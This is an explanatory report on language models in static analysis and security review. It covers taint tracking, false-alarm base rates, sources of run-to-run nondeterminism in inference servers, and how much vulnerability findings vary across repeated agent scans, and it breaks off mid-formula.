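# How reliable are language models at static analysis and security review?

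## What do language models do in static analysis, and what would make them reliable?

Static analysis means checking a program's code for faults without running it. Compilers do a simple form of it when they check that types match, and security teams use tools called analysers to search code for known kinds of flaw. Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, are now used alongside these tools. A model's reliability depends on how many of the faults it reports are real, how many of the real faults it reports, and whether a second identical run produces the same report.

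### An injection flaw and the warning it triggers

A web application that looks up a user might contain these lines of Python:

```python
name = request.GET.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line takes a visitor's text, the second pastes it into a command in the database language SQL, and the third runs the command. A visitor can carry out an SQL injection attack by sending `' OR '1'='1`, which makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table.

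GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* calls the visitor's request a source, a place where untrusted input enters, and the call to `cursor.execute` a sink, an operation that can do harm if such input reaches it. The text is tainted as it moves from source to sink. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, as GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains. It would therefore lose track of the input on the second line, where the program builds a new string. Taint tracking also treats anything derived from the input as tainted.

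Sanitising means making the input harmless before it reaches the sink, for instance by escaping the quotation marks. An analyser that recognises a sanitiser stops tracking there. If taint reaches the sink without passing through one, the analyser issues a warning, a report of a possible fault that may be a false alarm.

### Why conventional analysers repeat themselves and still raise false alarms

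A conventional analyser such as GitHub's CodeQL applies written rules to a structured representation of the code. The rules are deterministic, so running the same version on the same code should give the same warnings. Users depend on this consistency. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) points out that if results fluctuate, a developer who sees a warning disappear cannot tell whether the fix worked or the analysis varied.

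Time limits and parsing failures make static analysers less reliable, because a tool can return a stable, clean result for code it never properly examined. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran three analysers, including Semgrep, over 20,000 C and C++ cases. Every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% of its cases carried parser or timeout diagnostics.

The false alarms have a different cause. An analysis is sound if, within stated assumptions, it never rules out a fault that can occur. No algorithm can work out exactly what every program will do, so a sound analysis has to include some behaviour that never happens, and this can trigger false warnings. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Java test suite. The program puts three items in a list: a safe string, the visitor's input and another safe string. It deletes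 the first item, then takes the second of the remaining two, which is always the safe one. CodeQL still reports SQL injection because the visitor's input went into the list and an item from the list went into a query. To clear the warning, the tool would have to track positions within the list. Custom sanitisers that the tool does not recognise also cause false alarms.

These tools also miss real flaws. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto on program analysis, reports that every known realistic whole-program tool makes deliberately unsound choices. Some language features are so hard to model that handling them soundly would flood the user with spurious results, so designers leave them out. Analysers can also miss flaws that involve library functions, because they usually rely on hand-written summaries of how each call passes taint along instead of looking inside the function. Cao,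 Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, had a language model rewrite vulnerable JavaScript functions in ordinary-looking ways that left the flaw in place. When the model had three attempts per flaw, CodeQL missed 26% of 172 flows that it had detected before the rewrites. In one case, it missed the flaw because the rewrite built a shell command by joining the pieces of a list with a separator that CodeQL's summary did not cover.

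So one tool can over-report inside the code it models and under-report at the edges of that code. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* describes the use of sound analysis to prove that safety-critical embedded software has no runtime errors, but most industrial security scanning is shallower.

The false alarms take a lot of time to check. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 warnings from an in-house analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reviewers had judged 328 of them false. Each warning took 10 to 20 minutes to check, so the false ones took between 55 and 109 hours in total.

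### How a language model reads code

A language model handles text as tokens, which are fragments often a few characters long and differ from the tokens of a programming language. It writes its answer one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. It does not necessarily carry out the procedure that an analyser would. Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, found that GPT-4o and Gemini models of the time did well at ordinary coding tasks but were poor at writing out which functions call which and how data moves between variables. Those models are now old, but it still matters whether a model computed its verdict or only produced a plausible one.

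The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. It has to hold the instructions, the code and the model's own working. At roughly ten tokens a line, a project of a million lines is about ten million tokens. That exceeds most models' context windows, so they can be given only selected parts of the project at a time.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

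*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature. Suppose the next word is either "vulnerable", with a score of 2, or "safe", with a score of 1. The model writes "vulnerable" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "vulnerable" approaches 100%. This removes the randomness from sampling, but the output can still vary for other reasons.

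An agent scaffold is the program around a model that lets it open files, search and run commands in a loop. When the model requests a file, the scaffold adds the contents to the context, and the model then chooses its next request. Scaffolds such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let a model work through a project much larger than its context window, but an early choice about where to look affects everything the model reads afterwards.

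### Four jobs

**Finding faults.** The model, usually inside a scaffold, receives code and reports vulnerabilities. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two general agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 (both models since superseded), with five specialised model-based detectors and four conventional analysers. The general agents found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. The researchers also sampled 6,442 of the tools' warnings on 24 active open-source projects and found that 5,896 were false. Codex did much of that labelling, and people checked samples. The share of false reports varied widely between tools, and the lowest for any tool was 9% on C and C++ and 32% on Java. Costs varied as much. A detector using the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5 used about 225 million input tokens on one project,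 and the highest cost for a single project with that model was $1,248.

In **warning triage**, a conventional analyser produces warnings and the model decides which are real. ZeroFalse, a system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, gives the model CodeQL's warning, the path from source to sink, the surrounding code and notes on that class of flaw, then requires a verdict in a fixed format. Triage by a model is attractive because it is cheap, with each verdict in the Tencent study costing between 0.1 and 12 cents. But a wrong dismissal hides a real fault from everyone later in the process, so dismissing a warning should require stronger evidence than keeping it.

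**Supplying information to an analyser.** An analyser can follow taint only between the sources and sinks it is set up to recognise, and many projects have their own undocumented ones. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) presents AdaTaint, in which a model proposes sources and sinks from a project's interfaces, commit history and documentation, and a conventional engine does the tracing. In other systems, the model writes new checking rules. The engine applies the model's mistakes as consistently as its correct output, so a function wrongly listed as a sink can cause a false alarm wherever tainted data reaches it.

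**Reading specifications.** Some faults are visible only to someone who knows what the program should do. For example, if a network protocol's standard requires a receiver to discard messages with an impossible length field and the code accepts them, a rule about sources and sinks may miss the fault. A model can read the standard and compare it with the code. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) cites RFCAudit, an agent for finding functional bugs in network protocols. A model can also turn the standard's prose into rules for an analyser. Ferrara and colleagues consider this promising but say a person still has to verify the generated rules.

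### Precision, recall and repeatability

Let TP (true positives) stand for the real faults that a tool reports, FP (false positives) for its false alarms, and FN (false negatives) for the real faults it fails to report. The standard definitions, which *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) also uses, are:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported faults that are real
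- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real faults present that the tool reports

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Some call precision the "true positive rate", which in statistics normally means recall. "False alarm rate" is more confusing, because it can mean either the share of warnings that are false or the share of harmless items that trigger a warning, and the two can differ greatly.

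Repeatability needs several identical runs. If *n* runs use the same model, prompt and input, and a given finding appears in *k* of them, then:

- repeatability of the finding = *k* / *n*

An average over all the findings gives a figure for the tool. Correctness does not appear anywhere in the formula.

None of the three measures determines the others. A tool that flags every function has perfect recall but very low precision, while one that reports a single obvious fault may have perfect precision but very low recall. A model that fails to recognise a project's custom sanitiser may raise the same false alarm in ten runs out of ten, so that finding has 100% repeatability and zero precision. If a program has ten real faults and a model reports a random five of them in each run, with no false alarms, the model has perfect precision and 50% recall in every run, but a given fault appears in only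 half the runs on average.

A test's design can also fix the value of a metric regardless of how the models perform. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* tests models only on vulnerable functions, so false alarms are impossible and, as the paper notes, precision is always 1.

### A thousand warnings

Suppose an analyser issues 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. That proportion is realistic for some kinds of fault. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which over 95% of warnings about null pointers (references that point nowhere) in large projects such as the Linux kernel were false. Suppose a model then triages the 1,000 warnings, keeping 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

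| | Kept | Dismissed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real faults | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

The model judges roughly 95% of the warnings correctly, but about half of the warnings it keeps are false. Its precision is 45 / (45 + 47.5), or about 49%, at a recall of 90%. That is a large improvement on the original list's 5% precision, and it cuts the number of warnings left to review by more than 90%. However, the model also dismisses five real faults, which sit among some 907 warnings that perhaps nobody will open again. If the model is perfectly repeatable, a second run recovers none of the five.

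The cause is the rarity of real faults. Write *b* for the share of warnings that are real, *r* for the share of real ones that the model keeps, and *f* for the share of false ones that it keeps:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator largely determines precision. In the example, raising *r* from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 49% to 51%, while cutting *f* from 5% to 1% instead increases it to 83%.

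In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated how the rarity of attacks affects the reliability of systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an attack. Even if a detector caught every attack record and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

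Precision measured on one set of warnings therefore does not carry over to another. In the Tencent collection, 105 of the 433 warnings (about 24%) were real, so the imaginary triager, which accepts 90% of real warnings and 5% of false ones, would reach a precision of 85% there. Real faults are rarer when a model searches for them itself, because no analyser has first picked out the suspicious code. If the model judged each of 20,000 functions in a project with ten vulnerable ones, at the same rates, it would report nine real faults and about a thousand false ones.

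## Why does the same model give different answers about the same code?

A model may flag the SQL injection in the earlier example on one run and miss it on the next, with the same code and instructions. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most services choose each token partly at random. Answers can still differ with this randomness turned off. Those differences start with rounding on the server and grow as an agent acts on its own earlier output.

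### Sampling

In the temperature formula, dividing one token's probability by another's leaves only the gap between their scores:

*p*₁ / *p*₂ = exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

In the earlier example, "vulnerable" had a score of 2 and "safe" a score of 1, so at a temperature of 1 the odds were about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "vulnerable". Two independent runs would choose the same word with a probability of 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Most tokens are much more predictable, but an answer contains many of them. Even if two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at every token, they would produce the same 100 tokens only 37% of the time, and the same 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

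Many of these differences are harmless changes of wording. Others can affect the verdict, because a model computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it, including what it has already written. If it happens to write early on that a function "escapes" its input rather than "forwards" it, the rest of its reasoning and its verdict build on that word.

There are two standard ways to remove this randomness. One is to fix the seed, the starting value that determines the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens, which should give the same draws each time. The other is to set the temperature to zero, called greedy decoding, which eliminates the draws. Both methods work only if the scores are the same on every run, and on a shared server they often are not.

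### Rounding and the order of addition

A model's scores come from very long sums, and computers round as they add. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common for running models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, that is only enough to represent the even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256. So in bfloat16:

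(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits and gets 258 both ways, although it too has to round eventually.

A server can add the same numbers in a different order when the number of other requests it is handling changes, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post rejects another common explanation, which appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, do many additions at once, and on this explanation the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The post says that the computation that generates text normally contains no operation whose result depends on which part finishes first, and that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000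 times gives exactly the same result each time.

### How other users' requests change the result

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make much better use of the hardware. The batch grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the batch contains only this row, the kernel splits it between two processors so that neither is idle, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four rows, both processors have enough work without splitting, so each adds whole rows from left to right. With the numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1 in bfloat16, the split sum is 258 and the left-to-right sum is 256, while the true total is 259. Other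 users' requests affect the result only through the shape of the batch, which a user can neither see nor control.

The discrepancies are usually tiny, and they change the output only when two tokens nearly tie, as "vulnerable" and "safe" might in a security review. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

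Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran a small Qwen model through 32,640 token choices, processing each text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched exactly, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's account over the theory of a race inside the chip. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a separate comparison of numerical precisions, batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit.

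They also found that batching had no effect on the scores for 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but it changed the scores for 384-token texts at two of the three sizes. Someone who ran a short trial with only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that the server was deterministic.

A single different token can make two answers diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for a request typically began with hundreds of matching tokens, but after the first mismatch they almost immediately stopped matching token for token.

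### What happens at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o, the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy. On a college mathematics test, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and its wording varied between runs on every question. Longer outputs were less consistent. The researchers suspected that the variation came from techniques companies use to speed up their servers. They could not inspect the hosted systems, but a Llama model running on their own machines without those techniques gave identical output every time.

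Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the standard kernels with ones that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that differences in the order of addition made the texts diverge, because nothing else had to change. The count of 80 is a poor guide to how often a verdict on code would change, since both birthplaces are correct.

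Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured the accuracy of four small models, using greedy decoding, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16), the accuracy of one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers) on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its responses differed by up to 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy disappeared.

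That 9-point figure is probably near the upper end of what rounding can do. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, and the set-ups differed in hardware as well as load. On a set of easy programming problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.7 points. Still, the reasoning models varied more than the others on most of the tests. This may be because they write more tokens, which gives rounding more chances to change one, and because their top two candidates for the next token are often very close. Both conditions also apply when a reasoning model does security review.

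### Servers that give the same output every time

The most direct remedy is to use kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, a property called batch invariance. These kernels are slower because they can't always divide up a batch in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. They took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

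Other developers adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, in the same month. vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode, which operators can turn on with one setting on supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

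In these modes, a single request that requires deterministic output slows down the whole batch. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang generating 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the ordinary fast way and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the rest of the block and continues from there. Only requests that require determinism need this check, so the same 11 requests, one of them deterministic, ran at 911 tokens a second.

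Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system keeps the fast kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. It processes each user's prompt alone, then generates the answers in a batch padded with dummy entries to a constant size of 256. This was 15 to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode across three large models. But padding wastes computation when the server is nearly empty, so with only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. It would suit an overnight scan of thousands of functions better than one developer's interactive session. The researchers prove that the method is deterministic under stated assumptions, but they directly tested only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight output tokens for each prompt.

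A deterministic mode may also not cover every source of variation. A server can split a long prompt into pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, and either can change the arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores stayed identical to the last bit under such changes. On a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, it failed all 90 comparisons in which the server had split the prompt differently. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed some comparisons. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied.

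Vosti, the researchers' own server, has a machine-checked proof that such scheduling decisions do not affect a request's scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It currently runs on only one GPU. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the compiler and the GPU work correctly.

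Two other approaches leave the server's kernels unchanged. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, running everything in 32-bit arithmetic removed the flips but took about twice the memory and computation. They also trained a model to avoid near-ties. This reduced the share of its answers to mathematics problems that changed under batching from 54% to 38%, but lowered its accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

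### What users of hosted models can control

All of these systems have to run on the server, so a customer of a closed model can benefit only if the provider installs one. The controls providers do offer are weaker. OpenAI documents a seed setting that gives "mostly deterministic" outputs, and a fingerprint that identifies the combination of model weights and infrastructure behind each response. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in one of its APIs and does not offer it in the newer one.

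Even temperature zero is not always available. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. For now, a team that needs identical output every time has to run a model with openly available weights on a server it controls.

Hosted models can also change between runs. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" began to point to a new version of the model on November 24, 2026, and that the company will keep updating the model behind it. Scans that used this name on November 23 and November 25 would have used two different models. OpenAI announces such changes and recommends other model names for production software, but Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers can also replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone.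 Recording the model name, the date and any fingerprint with each scan makes such a change easier to recognise afterwards, but cannot bring back the old model.

### How agent runs drift apart

An agent given the same prompt twice may word a sentence slightly differently the second time, then run a different command and soon be working from different evidence.

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests check the fix. They paired three models with two agent scaffolds and tested each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend. The best and worst of ten identical repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of issues solved. Runs diverged later at temperature zero. For one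 model, the first difference typically came at the 56th token instead of the 5th, but the scores varied at least as much.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature zero to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The two outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote that it would search for the class in one run, and that it would check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

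In one run of a security review, an agent might open the file that sanitises a visitor's name before it reaches the database, and in the next run it might never open it. The agent would then reach opposite verdicts on whether the same database query is safe, and each would be reasonable given the code it had read.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked hosted coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The quality of the programs typically varied more between identical runs than average quality varied between the six combinations. Running a finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002, compared with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between agent runs, so almost all of the variation came from the agents writing different programs. The researchers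 fixed the agents' versions and the models' names, but not the load on the hosted servers or the exact build of each model, which they could not control. Their figures therefore combine every cause described so far, as would the variation a customer sees.

Small changes to the prompt have similar effects. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changing the spacing, punctuation, capitalization or order of examples substantially shifted performance, although the meaning stayed the same. Even a deterministic server can answer such prompts differently, because they are different inputs. A scaffold that puts the current time in its instructions, or lists files in whatever order the operating system returns them, can change the prompt without anyone noticing. An exact replay therefore needs the same tool outputs as well as the same server.

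### What determinism is good for

If a model's runs are deterministic, an auditor can rerun an analysis that reported a vulnerability, or dismissed a warning that later turned out to be real, and get the same reasoning and verdict. Determinism also makes the software around the model easier to debug, because an engineer who changes one part of it knows that any difference in the output comes from that change.

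Determinism does not make the verdict more likely to be right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a perfectly deterministic server that always returns the same meaningless token.

Even a deterministic model is also less useful than a conventional analyser for checking whether a fix has worked. When a conventional analyser stops reporting a flaw, its rules and its trace from source to sink can show why. With a model, editing the code changes the prompt, and any change to the prompt can alter which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. So its warning might disappear because the developer fixed the flaw, or because they renamed a variable.

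Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism can do harm. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they say that producing only one hides how uncertain the model is and can hide rare but dangerous outputs that would show up in a larger sample. They would prefer that servers keep the proportions of different answers stable, and that the answers keep the same meaning when their wording varies.

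There is some evidence that variation helps agents search. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature with one scaffold, but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Devstral-2, a stronger model, did equally well at both temperatures with the same scaffold. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of issues on an average single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Someone still has to pick out the successful attempt. SWE-bench has automated tests for that, but a person with five conflicting vulnerability reports usually has no such tests, which limits what repeated security scans can achieve.

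Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger against greedy decoding than against deterministic servers, because a deterministic server doesn't have to use greedy decoding. vLLM's own example of its batch-invariant mode uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. A team could scan a project with five different seeds, get five different searches, and repeat any of them exactly on the same server as long as the code and the tools' outputs stayed the same. If only the third search found a vulnerability, the team could replay it to see how the model found the vulnerability.

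## How much do security findings vary, and does repeating the scan help?

Identical scans of the same program often report different vulnerabilities. Repeating a scan usually finds more real vulnerabilities, but each extra run tends to add fewer than the last, and false alarms accumulate too. If the model makes the same mistake about a vulnerability in every run, repeating the scan will not reveal it.

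### Six models and four WordPress plugins

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel et al., 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The models ran as agents with access to the full source code and searched each plugin under five prompts. The researchers ran each combination of model, plugin and prompt three times, for a total of 360 scans, and checked whether each report described the known vulnerability.

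The table shows the share of the 20 combinations of prompt and plugin in which each model found it. The last column shows the share of combinations that had the same outcome in all three runs. Newer versions have replaced most of these models.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Overall | Same outcome every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
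| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 50% | 50% | 45% | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 succeeded in exactly seven of the 20 combinations in every run, but in a different seven each time, and half of the combinations had mixed outcomes across runs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found the same pattern in tools that look for malicious "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. Over three runs, the tools' overall scores barely changed in most settings, but two of the tools changed their verdicts on 57% and 64% of the skills in one collection.

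Neef and colleagues' measure of consistency also counts missing the same fault three times as consistent. Gemini's figures imply that, of the 20 combinations, it always succeeded in nine, always failed in ten and varied in only one. No model ever found the flaw in one of the plugins, so five of the 20 combinations count as perfectly consistent for every model. Without that plugin, consistency drops from 95% to 93% for Gemini and from 50% to 33% for the two Qwen models.

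The size of a plugin's code did not determine whether the models found its flaw. The one plugin whose flaw every model missed was Responsive Lightbox, which has about 17,000 lines of PHP. That flaw lets an attacker plant a script in a comment, and the script then runs in other visitors' browsers. FormGent has about 331,000 lines, yet every model found its flaw at least once, and Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini found it under every prompt.

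Responsive Lightbox escapes the visitor's text to make it harmless, but then edits the result with a pattern-matching rule that can make it dangerous again. In the logs, models that reached this code noticed the escaping and concluded that the code was safe. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, and the models may have assumed that it stayed off. All 90 scans of the plugin missed the flaw, so there is little reason to expect another scan to find it.

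Prompts that named the type of vulnerability generally worked better than open-ended ones, the shortest of which just told the agent to "Find vuln." A short prompt naming the type gave the best results for three of the six models. Longer instructions made little difference overall. Exceptions included MiniMax, which did worst with the detailed prompt that named the type. To use prompts that name the type, someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a program would have to run a separate scan for each likely type of flaw.

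The open-ended prompts also tended to produce longer reports, including one from Claude that listed 48 findings. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, but the researchers could check only whether the four known flaws were among them. Their results therefore measure recall on those four flaws but not precision.

### Which findings come back

Snyk, a security company that sells a conventional analyser called Snyk Code, published a more detailed test of repeatability in June 2026. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models review ten small JavaScript projects. They ran each of five combinations of model and effort setting five times per project, 250 scans in total, and compared the models' findings with 44 that Snyk Code had reported in the same projects.

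The models produced 158 distinct findings that matched one of Snyk Code's, counting each combination of model and setting separately. Of these, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Another 161 findings matched none of Snyk Code's. About half of those (80) appeared in only one run, and 22 appeared in all five.

The reference list contains only what Snyk's own product reports, so these results don't establish that real findings recur in repeated scans and false ones don't. Snyk Code scores 100% by definition, and a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that Snyk Code missed. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a measure of agreement, not accuracy.

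Two of the unmatched findings appeared in all 25 scans of their projects, so counting how often they appear cannot separate the false one from the one that is probably real. The false one is a report of SQL injection in a function called `dbQuery`, which receives what looks like an SQL command with a visitor's input pasted into it. The function only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The other finding is in code that pastes an identifier into a command that deletes records from a real database. Tal and colleagues think it is probably a real flaw that Snyk Code missed.

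The scoring may also exaggerate the difference between matched and unmatched findings. A model's finding matched one of Snyk Code's if it named the same type of vulnerability, even in a different file. But two unmatched findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line number all agreed. If a model pointed to a slightly different line in each run, the scoring could count a single issue as several findings, each appearing in only one run.

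The models also differed greatly from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 unmatched findings, 37 of them in only one run. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared at least twice. Being stable did not make a model thorough. On the largest project, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in every run and missed every path traversal flaw on Snyk Code's list each time. (Path traversal flaws let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.)

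Scans also find real flaws in one run and miss them in another. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran the same scanner twice with each of 24 model configurations and counted only security flaws that had outside confirmation. Depending on the configuration, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run appeared in both. A single run therefore found, on average, about 68% to 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together. This is better evidence than Snyk's of how much real findings vary, because it does not depend on one product's list.

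### From GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

Researchers have known since the first serious tests of language models on security that answers can vary between runs. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the SecLLMHolmes test framework in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* and ran some short examples ten times each. At the recommended temperature of 0.2, the five best models all changed their answers on at least one test. At temperature zero, GPT-4 and one of Google's models still did. One example contained a C function that could write past the end of its memory buffer. Also at temperature zero, GPT-4 spotted this in eight of ten runs when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, in two when the prompt called it a security expert, and in none when the prompt gave it no role.

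Agents' findings varied more on whole applications. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 4 searched one Python application three times for flaws that let a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. The prompt was the same each time, but the runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings. In Semgrep's main experiment, Claude Code had reported ten such flaws in the same application, and Semgrep's reviewers judged all ten to be real. If they were right, the run with three findings missed at least seven real flaws. This application was unusual, since Claude Code's precision across all 11 applications and six types of flaw was only 14%.

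Findings still vary between runs with newer models. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents a system of agents that searches the firmware and chip designs responsible for a device's basic security. In five runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and three in all five. These issues remained after the agents reviewed their initial candidates and discarded most of them. An average run ended with nine issues, about seven of which had a working demonstration, so many of the issues that appeared only once were probably real.

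Results also vary when agents have to build a working attack. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents such as Claude Code with Opus 5 two attempts at attacking mobile applications. When both attempts succeeded, the agent almost always exploited the same vulnerability, but an agent that succeeded once could easily fail the next time.

### How many runs does it take?

Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of reporting a particular fault, and that the runs are independent. One run misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

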